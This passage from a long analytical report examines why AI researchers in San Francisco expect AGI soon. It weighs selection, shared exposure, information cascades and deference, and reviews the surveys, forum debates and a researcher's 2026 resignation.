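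Staff at a lab can come to agree through shared exposure, but managers influence what they are exposed to. A lab whose founders expect larger models to lead to AGI will train larger models, and its staff will learn a lot about how those models improve and little about approaches nobody there tried. The founders' initial beliefs can therefore affect what later recruits learn, even though the recruits are responding to real evidence.

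The model also implies that, within a company, screening should produce the most agreement among researchers, whose decisions to join or stay depend on what they expect from AI, and less among people like Marcus, who maintains the billing software. If colleagues' talk produces the agreement, Marcus's expected date for AGI should move towards the researchers' after he arrives. Joint learning complicates this test, because researchers also see more of the evidence.

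### Hiring forecasters for their forecasts

Hiring by belief matters most when the job is forecasting AGI, because other people rely on the forecasts. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, argued about such hiring in 2025. Former employees of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Some members were dismayed that people from a group they associated with reducing risk had gone on to speed up AI.

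One participant questioned whether a group that hired only people committed to short timelines could forecast well, since its forecasts would repeat the opinions it had hired for. He pointed out that one of Mechanize's founders, a former Epoch employee, thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. This is evidence that Epoch did not hire only people who believed in short timelines.

His opponent denied wanting to hire by timeline. In a text that ChatGPT had drafted and he fully endorsed, he proposed that a group should hire people with varied forecasts but insist on shared rules of conduct, such as not leaving to found a company that would undermine the group's mission. He conceded in the same text that people willing to accept such rules might already lean towards the more alarmed view. The critic thought this concession defeated the proposal, because people would ignore weak rules and strong ones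 would put off anyone who didn't share the worry behind them.

A third participant thought the tension was real but that both risks deserved weight. People can expect AGI late and still think it dangerous. He was very unsure when it would come and thought a catastrophe unlikely, but he did not want anyone to hurry. I find his concession that the tension was real the most useful part of the exchange, because it shows how an employer could select for short timelines without wanting to. The strength of this effect depends on how closely fear of AI correlates with short timelines among applicants, and nobody in the dispute gave a figure for that.

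### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Schneider's account predicts that people who don't fit in will leave, so a lab whose culture centres on imminent AGI might lose its doubters and keep its believers. Coxon's departure, the most prominent of 2026, did not fit this pattern.

Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast quantities of data. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* describes him as a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. This is attraction in Schneider's sense, but what attracted him was the company's attitude to safety, not its timelines. A week before he left, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer. He resigned on 8 September and decided to leave the industry.

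He left because he disagreed about how to respond to AGI, not about how soon it would arrive. Fortune quotes his warning that "these will soon be superhuman systems" and that progress is not slowing. In posts quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves, a conclusion he rejected. In the interview reported by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on.

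Departures like his make a company's staff more uniform in accepting the race, but reduce the share with short timelines. In a lab where 80 of 100 people have short timelines, the share falls to 78% if ten of those 80 leave, and rises to 89% if ten doubters leave instead. An outsider who knows only that ten people quit can't tell which way the share moved.

News coverage does not show how many doubters quit AI labs. Ghaffary reported that several people working on safety had resigned from major labs in recent months, and Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. An engineer who leaves because he is tired of hearing about superintelligence is unlikely to attract such an audience, so attrition may still be removing doubters unnoticed.

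Coxon's financial choices give some evidence that he was sincere. Mills reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so gave up his stake. He also kept his OpenAI shares, which could lose value in a panic about AI. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as salesmanship, but sincerity doesn't show how he came by the belief. He may have held it before he joined OpenAI, taken it from colleagues, or formed it while training models. His own account suggests that he formed it by watching the models improve, since he appealed to progress that "we have all witnessed".

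He also compared the two companies, writing that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes. He is one of the few people who have worked at both and described them publicly, although he had only four months at Anthropic. The difference he noticed could come from sorting, if worried people prefer Anthropic, as he did, or from what each company tells its staff.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, several former colleagues and other lab employees backed him in public. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. Coxon had also claimed that many researchers used measured language in public but were deeply worried in private, according to Outlook Business. If he was right, his post mostly changed what people were willing to say, which an observer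 could mistake for a belief spreading from person to person.

### Information cascades

Public statements and choices can also change what people think. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all copy the same mistake. In their model, people decide one after another. Each has some private information and sees the earlier choices but not the information behind them.

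Suppose engineers start out thinking AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2030, and they decide in turn whether to plan their careers around it arriving by then. Each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. Anna goes first and follows her impression. If Ben's impression matches her choice, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he flips a coin.

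Suppose Anna and Ben both plan for AGI by 2030, and Carla, who chooses next, has the opposite impression. Anna's choice is evidence for AGI by 2030 at odds of 3 to 2. Ben's is weaker evidence, at odds of 8 to 7, because he might have flipped a coin. Together they give odds of 12 to 7, which outweigh the odds of 3 to 2 against from Carla's own impression, so she copies them. Dev, who chooses after Carla, knows that she would have copied them whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. He and everyone after him copy too, which is called an information cascade.

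Anna and Ben both choose correctly 48% of the time and both choose wrongly 28% of the time. In the other 24% of cases their choices differ and cancel out, leaving the next two engineers in the same position as Anna and Ben were. A cascade therefore eventually forms, and it is wrong about 37% of the time (28/76). The chance that none has formed after ten engineers is below one in 1,000.

If 101 engineers pooled their private impressions and followed the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time, but in a cascade they are right only 63% of the time, barely better than one engineer alone. An outsider who saw 50 engineers agree, and knew how they had decided, should also be only 63% confident in their conclusion. Everyone in the model knows that the agreement rests on little evidence, so modest new public evidence can overturn it.

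People who discuss AGI timelines state probabilities, which carry more information than the choices in this model. If Anna says 60%, and Ben has heard her and says 69%, Carla can work out that his impression agreed with Anna's. If he says 50%, she can work out that it didn't. She can then add her own impression without losing theirs. People also publish their reasons, argue in no fixed order, and change their minds when a new AI model comes out. Fresh public evidence arrives every few weeks, so a cascade that rested on two people's impressions should not last long.

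The cascade model fits better when people know what others concluded but not why. Some researchers don't share their arguments because they fear helping somebody build AGI sooner, so their friends learn the date they expect but not the reasons for it. The model also suits yes-or-no decisions. An engineer in Toronto may see three gifted friends take jobs at San Francisco labs and follow them, without learning whether they expected AGI or just liked the salary. A cascade could therefore help explain who lives in the city, even if it explains little about the dates they give.

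### Whom people defer to

People can also lose track of evidence simply by repeating a number without saying where they got it. Sam Clarke, a researcher at the AI policy research centre GovAI, raised this worry in October 2022 in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. He suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked out their own, and that they treated one another's numbers as independent when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. People would then be too confident, and groups whose members talked mostly to each other would settle on similar dates for no good reason.

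The engineers in the cascade model know that most of their predecessors were copying, and discount them accordingly. Clarke worried about people who don't know this, so they become more confident each time they hear the same estimate repeated. He suggested that people say whom they are relying on, for example that they defer to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most.

A commenter on his post described such a chain from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis turned out well, but the dozen people had given the commenter little more evidence than Hassabis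 alone would have.

Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong that month, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves, meaning their own independent view, and Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had written a long report forecasting transformative AI. Each was at least twice as common as the third. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named at least twice as often as anyone below them. Giving more weight to first choices than to third ones changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

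The named experts were also not independent of each other. *AI timelines deference*, the code page for the analysis, puts Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster, together with Cotra's report, because their views were highly correlated. It puts Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, in another. Someone who named all three people in the first cluster was therefore relying on closer to one and a half independent views than three.

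The survey is four years old, and its respondents were self-selected. The published results don't separate Bay Area residents from other forum users. They also don't show how much weight respondents gave to the people they named, or where deferring ends and holding an independent view begins. One reader thought respondents might claim an independent view because having one was admired, and suggested treating the results as a list of the people respondents claim to defer to.

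One respondent who commented on the results, for example, thought they had probably answered that they relied on their own view, but now doubted they'd had one. They described having confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up by spending time with a group. Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo had said five or seven years, and the "vibes" of those estimates had "trickled down" to the respondent, who would have given the forecasts less weight if they had seen them for the first time.

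This is good evidence that deference happened, but not that it shortened anyone's timelines. An estimate of 2040 or 2050 was well beyond "a few years", so a person in 2022 who expected AGI within five years and gave Cotra's view some weight would have moved towards a later date. Whether deference shortens a group's timelines depends on whom its members trust and what those people think at the time.

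Cotra later wrote that she now defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group in Berkeley, because they understand the arguments as well as she does and have far more practical experience of frontier systems. Anyone who still defers to her is therefore indirectly deferring to them. Her reason matters when comparing the explanations because it means that deference can pass on what a few people learned from direct exposure.

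Some forecasters try to limit the problem. In a more recent discussion, *broad timelines*, a commenter said that the probabilities they state are usually closer to the view they would hold without deferring to anyone, in order "to avoid deference cascades". They added that their own view is hard to separate from other people's, because it came from talking to many people. Another commenter, on Clarke's post, had argued that when someone gives you a technical reason why AGI is near, you may believe you are weighing the reason when you are really trusting the person. That commenter also pointed out that you heard the reason because somebody chose to tell you, and that you may never hear the counterarguments.

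### First-person accounts

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that money and social pressure pushed people towards short timelines. She said that leaders of ambitious projects get more funding if they promise results soon, and gave the Human Brain Project as an example. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and it received €1.3 billion from the European Union. She thought that fear of rivals encouraged secrecy, which stopped outsiders from checking the claims. She also thought that researchers punished critics, citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom AI researchers shunned after he attacked their methods in 1965, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, whom many of them had criticised on Twitter.

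The replies weakened parts of this. Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex, answered that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, not businesses, and that one could find groups with the opposite bias. Someone else replied that nonprofits and universities also gain from declaring a technology dangerous, since people then come to them for advice. Another commenter thought that the pressure inside AI research favoured long timelines, because researchers who remembered earlier funding collapses feared that hype would cause another, which made scepticism the respectable view. The AI professor Zachary Lipton, whose criticism of Marcus she had quoted, objected that it was quoted without its context and that he was more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. His hostility to Marcus therefore can't have been a defence of short timelines.

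Taylor described a motive but did not show that it changed anyone's beliefs. She also did not claim to have felt the pressure herself, so her essay is more an argument about incentives than testimony. It did influence some readers, one of whom wrote that it "helped give me permission" to stop treating timelines as central, which suggests that they had felt some social pressure to treat them that way. A commenter who had written in 2019 about professionals' efforts to manage hype returned six years later to say that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

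Kokotajlo has claimed the opposite, that cascades make timelines too long. At a time when the median in Cotra's report was about 2055, he called forecasts of more than 20 years "long". Another user objected that this presented his own view as a consensus and might feed an information cascade. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a big problem but thought that without them people's timelines would be shorter, "at least in our community". He had polled readers of one of his posts, and their own timelines were notably shorter than the ones they held after taking other people's opinions into account. He added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often avoided saying so, partly to avoid helping anyone build it and partly because the public thought such views were crazy.

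He described the poll and the silence as weak evidence, and his readers were not a random sample. The direction of the effect is still informative, because these readers belonged to a community with short timelines and deference made their estimates later. They were probably deferring to experts outside the community as well as to each other. Deference could instead shorten the timelines of a San Francisco engineer who trusts only her colleagues. The stigma he described has also probably weakened in the Bay Area since then, now that chief executives talk openly about superintelligence, so fear of seeming odd may silence doubters there instead.

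The most detailed account of a change of mind is Barnett (2022), *Updating my AI timelines*. Matthew Barnett had offered in April of that year to bet against people with short timelines, and had begun to feel that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy". In December he announced that he had changed his mind and gave six reasons:

- ChatGPT and other language models had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier than he had thought.
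- He had built a forecasting model, and its median date was 2037.
- He had thought more about AI speeding up its own development.
- He had underestimated the gains from training larger models, and how fast companies might pay for them.
- Almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines, and he thought he should move substantially too, "even after adjusting for the bandwagon effect".
- He now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years, not twenty.

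His new median was 2047, with 2035 the most likely single year. He was forecasting transformative AI rather than AGI, and he defined its arrival as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. He thought dangerous and highly capable AI could arrive well before that.

On this account, one of Barnett's six reasons was social influence, and he had tried to correct for it. But his reasons overlap, because ChatGPT had come out days earlier and had presumably impressed some of the people whose timelines were shortening. Treating his reaction and theirs as separate evidence would count some of the same evidence twice. A commenter who had made essentially the same observations of ChatGPT concluded that AI was riskier but kept the same timeline, so the observations alone did not require a shorter one. Barnett also remarked that he should perhaps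 have trusted a model he had built earlier, which forecast human-level language models by 2030. His own analysis had pointed to an earlier date than he was willing to believe, which fits Kokotajlo's claim better than Taylor's.

Almost none of this testimony is about moving to San Francisco. One exception comes from an AI researcher who lived there for several years and later began spending his weekdays in Palo Alto. He wrote that people in the city told him only a few thousand people in the world were doing meaningful work, and that this attitude began shaping his outlook "in subtle ways", even though he didn't subscribe to it. He felt he had room to think when he was away from the city. He was describing his views on what matters, not on when AGI will arrive. He also found that students at Stanford took AGI seriously.

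If several people report that their estimates came partly from friends, this shows that friends do influence some people's estimates. Such admissions are more credible because they are slightly embarrassing. But nobody can report what they would believe if they had lived elsewhere. Selection is especially hard for the people involved to notice. Lena arrived expecting AGI by 2030, so she never felt any pressure and would truthfully say so. Marcus might also deny being influenced, if he remembers his colleagues' arguments but not his wish to agree with them.

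People are often wrong about why they chose or believe something, even in trivial cases. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that they had asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Similarly, an engineer who says the evidence convinced her may be right, but her explanation is weak evidence if she would give the same one after deferring to her colleagues.

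People who now expect AGI by 2030 may also think they came to that view earlier than they did. Barnett's case avoids this problem because his bet and his change of mind are both on record, eight months apart. Few of the people who moved to San Francisco are likely to have written down a forecast before moving.

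## Surveys that compare groups of AI researchers

Researchers lack forecasts made before people moved to San Francisco, so they have mostly compared existing groups, such as people who work on AGI with other AI researchers, or staff of AI companies with economists. None of these studies compares San Francisco with other places, but they are still relevant because AGI research and the companies that pay for it are concentrated in the Bay Area.

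### Predictions collected by 2015

MIRI, the Berkeley institute that Nate Soares joined, had collected public statements, made over several decades, about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sorted the people who made these statements into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It then gave each statement one date, roughly the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

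Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reported that among predictions made since 2000, the median for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians as 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

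The groups were tiny. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups. About 85% of 13 people is 11. If 29 people were split at random into groups of 13 and 16, at least 11 of the 13 would fall on the early side of the other group's median roughly 3% to 6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. A colleague of Grace's sorted people into the groups quickly, partly from his own knowledge of the field, and he probably already knew some of the predictions.

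AI Impacts attributed the gap mainly to selection. A person's timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI research. Experts will therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they became equally well informed.

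Suppose there are 90 equally well-informed AI researchers, of whom 30 expect human-level AI in 2030, 30 in 2050 and 30 in 2070. Half of those who say 2030 go into AGI research, along with a fifth of those who say 2050 and a tenth of those who say 2070. The 24 AGI researchers then give an average date of 2040, and the 66 in other areas give an average of about 2054. The gap is almost 14 years, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

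AI Impacts treated the observed gap as a rough upper limit on selection bias. The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. Wishful thinking and other biases could also have made the AGI researchers' dates earlier, and few things seemed likely to make them later, so selection should account for no more than the whole gap. Some of the gap also arises because optimists leave other areas, which makes the people who stay a little too pessimistic as a group. In the example, the AGI researchers' dates are 10 years too early and the others' dates are less than four years too late.

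The limit holds only if nothing else makes AGI researchers' dates later, and AI Impacts conceded that expertise could. If AGI researchers knew more about the obstacles and so gave dates 10 years later, selection could have made their dates 28 years earlier and still left a gap of 18 years.

AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise alone could also have produced the gap. Being close to the work may let AGI researchers see sooner than others that human-level AI is coming. This is the privileged-access explanation of San Francisco's beliefs, applied to a subfield.

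### The shapes of the curves

Grace tried to tell the explanations apart. For each group she drew a curve showing the share of people who expected human-level AI by each year, and she asked what each explanation would do to the AGI researchers' curve:

- Planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, would shorten everybody's expected wait by the same fraction, for example by half.
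- Selection would make the curve look like the early part of the other AI researchers' curve, or like the whole of it with the early dates heavily weighted.
- Expertise might remove dates that nobody with inside knowledge finds plausible, or squeeze the predictions into a narrower band.

The two groups' predictions differed by about five years among their most optimistic members and by at least 60 years among their least optimistic. The planning fallacy fits this pattern, since halving turns a wait of 10 years into five and a wait of 120 years into 60. Selection fits too, because someone who expects AGI in the 22nd century is unlikely to make a career of it, so the latest dates would be missing. They would also be missing if expertise brought informed people's predictions closer together. Grace concluded that all three explanations lead to similar graphs and roughly fit the data, and that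 little could be inferred from the graphs' shapes.

With 13 and 16 predictions, a single person moves a curve by six to eight percentage points, which hides fine differences in shape. More data would have helped only a little, because even smooth curves could not separate explanations that predict nearly the same shape. Grace also left out social influence. If AGI researchers had adopted one another's dates, their predictions would also have bunched together, much as they would if the researchers shared good evidence.

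She still found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap. That is a reasonable judgement about how people choose careers, but the graphs do not support it over the alternatives. AI Impacts nevertheless thought a bias likely, partly because the observed curves matched those that selection would produce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still cites AI Impacts when warning that expert surveys may over-represent optimists.

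### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Public statements come from people who like to make predictions, and Grace noted that such people have shorter timelines than people surveyed more randomly. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who recently published at certain leading AI conferences, inviting either all of them or a random half. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest edition.

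The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest edition, says that respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 edition and 2047 in the 2023 edition. AI Impacts published the new results in September 2026 but collected the answers from publishing researchers in December 2024, so they don't take into account any AI models released since. Differences between these results and Anthropic's August 2026 poll could therefore come from the different dates as well as the different respondents.

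The wording also has a large effect. When the survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found another wording effect in the 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked a random half of respondents for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first question and 34 years away with the second. This 17-year difference is almost as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in 2015.

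#### Region

The clearest difference in these surveys is regional. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In the 2016 survey, the Asian group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, and the North American group gave the same chance within 74 years (Grace et al., 2018). In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 comparison group also includes respondents from Europe and elsewhere.

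Living in San Francisco cannot explain this gap, since people choose their undergraduate university before they take a job in AI. The survey does not show the cause. Countries may differ in their attitudes to technology or in the sorts of students who go into AI. But the gap shows that large differences in timelines can arise among people who publish at the same conferences, without the influence of living in the Bay Area.

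It could also produce a small part of the San Francisco gap. Suppose 60% of AI researchers in the Bay Area had studied in Asia, compared with 40% elsewhere, and where they work doesn't affect what they believe. An 11-year gap between researchers who studied in Asia and those who didn't would then make the Bay Area's average date about two years earlier. This would be selection on background rather than on the belief itself.

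The survey can't test this because it groups respondents by where they studied rather than where they work, so an engineer who studied in Delhi and works in Palo Alto counts as Asian.

#### Employer and subfield

Employers and subfields made much less difference, although the surveys measured them crudely. Grace and colleagues used public data to record whether respondents worked in industry or academia, and tested whether this and other characteristics were associated with earlier or later HLMI dates. Most had no statistically significant association. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% among both industry and academic researchers. But "industry" could include a bank's fraud-detection team as well as OpenAI, so averaging could hide a difference between AI companies and everyone else.

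The closest comparison of subfields is between conferences. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the main general machine learning conferences, and people who had published only at the four other venues gave HLMI dates about three months apart. In 2015, the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was 18 years. But the conferences don't separate people who are trying to build AGI from people who are not, so the result is weak evidence about whether the 2015 gap still exists.

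Respondents' time in the field had no significant effect on their HLMI dates either. This doesn't rule out that years of contact with other AI researchers shorten people's timelines. The analysis divided only about 200 people into four groups, so it could have missed an effect. The most experienced respondents also entered the field when few people expected AGI soon, so they may have started with later dates, which could have offset the effect of longer contact with colleagues.

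Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although their forecasts varied widely. Many respondents must therefore have misjudged either the typical view or their distance from it. They may have inferred the typical view from people they know, who may be unusually like them. This would make a local consensus feel like a general one, but the question was not designed to test that.

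#### Who took part

Only 15% of the people with working email addresses responded in 2023, and 10% of those invited did in the newest edition. Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part by offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, although the invitations named AI Impacts and linked to its earlier surveys. They also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would move the overall HLMI date by less than a year if people there share the views of respondents who studied in Asia.

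The largest imbalance was among people who worked in industry, the group most relevant to this report. They were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Grace and colleagues found no evidence of a strong participation bias, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate. But the researchers could compare the two groups only on publicly recorded characteristics, and did not know what non-respondents believed about AGI.

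Employees of the leading companies may also be missing because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the newest edition thinks that researchers at these companies are probably under-represented for this reason. Someone who spends two years training models at a San Francisco lab and publishes nothing is never invited, so better response rates would not fix the problem. The survey is good evidence about what publishing AI researchers think, but much weaker evidence about the people whose short timelines need explaining.

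### AI company staff, economists and forecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and recruited AI company staff directly. It asked five groups how likely it was that AI progress by the end of 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outperform every freelance software engineer and paralegal, write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and control robots that can help in any home or factory. Respondents were to consider what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

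| Group | Final sample | Recruitment | Chance of rapid progress (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | Authors on AI, growth or technology; speakers at AI conferences; staff of leading departments; well-known economists | 7–20% |
| AI industry professionals | 27 | Random research and engineering staff at companies picked for computing power, model performance or funding | 5–20% (pooled with AI policy researchers) |
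| AI policy researchers | 25 | Staff of US think tanks, research institutions and government-affiliated organisations | 5–20% (pooled with AI industry professionals) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | Existing contacts with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | An online platform for survey participants | 5–25% |

On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Karger and colleagues pooled the industry and policy professionals as "AI experts", and this group, like the others, considered rapid progress the least likely of the three scenarios. The middle half of its answers covers nearly the same range as the middle half of the economists' answers. The groups disagreed more about the effects of rapid progress. If it happened, the median AI expert expected the US economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late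 2040s, and the median economist expected 3.5%. Overall, disagreement was larger within groups than between them.

If AI company staff really thought this much like economists, there would be less to explain. This seems to conflict with the finding that Anthropic's staff, on average, expected AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030. But the two results may be compatible, because the rapid scenario also requires capable robots and prize-winning books, and someone might expect AI to do most office work by 2030 without expecting either. The AI industry group also came from companies that develop or apply advanced AI, not only in San Francisco, and pooling it with think-tank staff may hide a difference between the two.

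The sample is the bigger problem. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists, AI industry professionals and policy researchers, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey and 121 remained after eligibility checks. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. Engineers who think AGI is two years away may have been less willing to give up a working day, so the survey may have missed the people with the shortest timelines. People who find the subject gripping may also have been more likely to take part. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists to match the people they had invited, but they did not reweight the AI experts. They advise treating the smaller groups' answers as describing the participants, not their professions.

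### A survey of AI safety leaders

AI safety leaders differ much more from other researchers. A February 2026 survey asked attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, when they expected AGI. Of the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, half gave a median date between about 2032 and 2037. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, by one reader's estimate from a published graph.

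Another reader of the results cautioned that selection affects who is in the group. People who think AGI is very far away are less likely to find AI safety urgent, so they are less likely to become leaders in the field. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The group would therefore have short timelines even if its members had never influenced one another. The reader thought this effect was weaker for timelines than for concern about AI, since being concerned is almost a condition of joining the field.

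The respondents' agreement with one another also needs explaining. One participant in the discussion pointed to the question's wording, which seemed to ask about AI that could do 90% of something instead of all of it. Another thought the main reason was that the surveys had asked different people. Time may also explain some of the difference, since the surveys were more than two years apart, and the AI Impacts date moved five years earlier between late 2023 and late 2024 alone.

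Even if the question matched perfectly, the narrow range of dates would be as hard to interpret as Grace's curves, because hiring, career choices and persuasion would all remove people who expect AGI in 2100. Although the group was selected for worry about AI, its members mostly put AGI six to eleven years away, which is later than the most alarmed people at the San Francisco labs expect.

### City, entry belief and years in the job

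None of these surveys reports forecasts by the city where people work, their entry belief or their years in their current job. The nearest substitutes are the region of a person's first degree for city and time in the field for years in the job, and there is no substitute for entry belief.

No survey records city, so none can show how much answers differ between San Francisco and other places when people with similar jobs answer the same question in the same month. Without data on years in the job, nobody can even roughly compare new arrivals at a company with people who have been there for five years. Without data on what people believed when they started, a gap of any size could come from selection, social influence or shared exposure, for the reasons given in the example of the three worlds.

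Respondents' cities would be fairly easy to add. Grace and colleagues used public sources to look up the region and type of employer of 958 people, and could have looked up their city the same way. Entry beliefs are harder to collect, because someone has to ask people what they expect before they move.

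## Forecasts by the same people over time

Panel data, collected by questioning the same people repeatedly, avoid one problem that the group surveys could not solve. If an engineer is a natural optimist, she was one last year too. Her optimism may explain why she expects AGI early, but it doesn't by itself explain why her date moved from 2035 to 2030. Comparing her answers over time removes the effect of any trait that stays the same, provided the trait affects her answer equally each year. The hypothetical optimists who adopted short timelines faster than their colleagues, whatever their friends believed, don't meet that condition.

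Panel data still leave the problem of period effects, which are events that change everyone's forecasts at about the same time. Suppose Tomás, an engineer in Madrid, predicts in January 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2038. He moves to San Francisco in March, and in December he predicts 2031. An impressive new model came out in between, and the engineers who stayed in Madrid moved their forecast from 2039 to 2033. Tomás would probably have moved his date by six of those seven years if he had stayed. Without his old colleagues' answers, the whole change would look like local influence. The seventh year may not be social influence either. If engineers in San Francisco use new models all day while those in Madrid mostly read about them, one release can change forecasts in the two cities by different amounts, even if nobody persuades anyone.

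Period effects can be much larger than six years. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the site's median date for a demanding kind of AGI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within one year in the early 2020s. To qualify, a system must pass as human to a questioner trying to expose it as a machine, and must have robotic skills such as assembling a car after a demonstration. Someone who moved to Berkeley that year and shortened their timeline by 20 years would have shifted less than the Metaculus median.

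### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask the same people questions about AI every month. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

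FRI compared each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) and concluded that the four groups largely predict similar futures. At the 5% threshold FRI used, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be somewhat more than chance usually produces, but they are not independent because the same people answered many questions, so the excess is hard to interpret.

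This result counts against the idea that working in the AI industry shortens people's timelines in general. It is weaker evidence about the San Francisco labs, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the comparison pools them with the other 56. FRI also found that its median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of these companies had forecast in public. The staff on the panel may disagree with their bosses, or there may be too few of them to shift their group's median.

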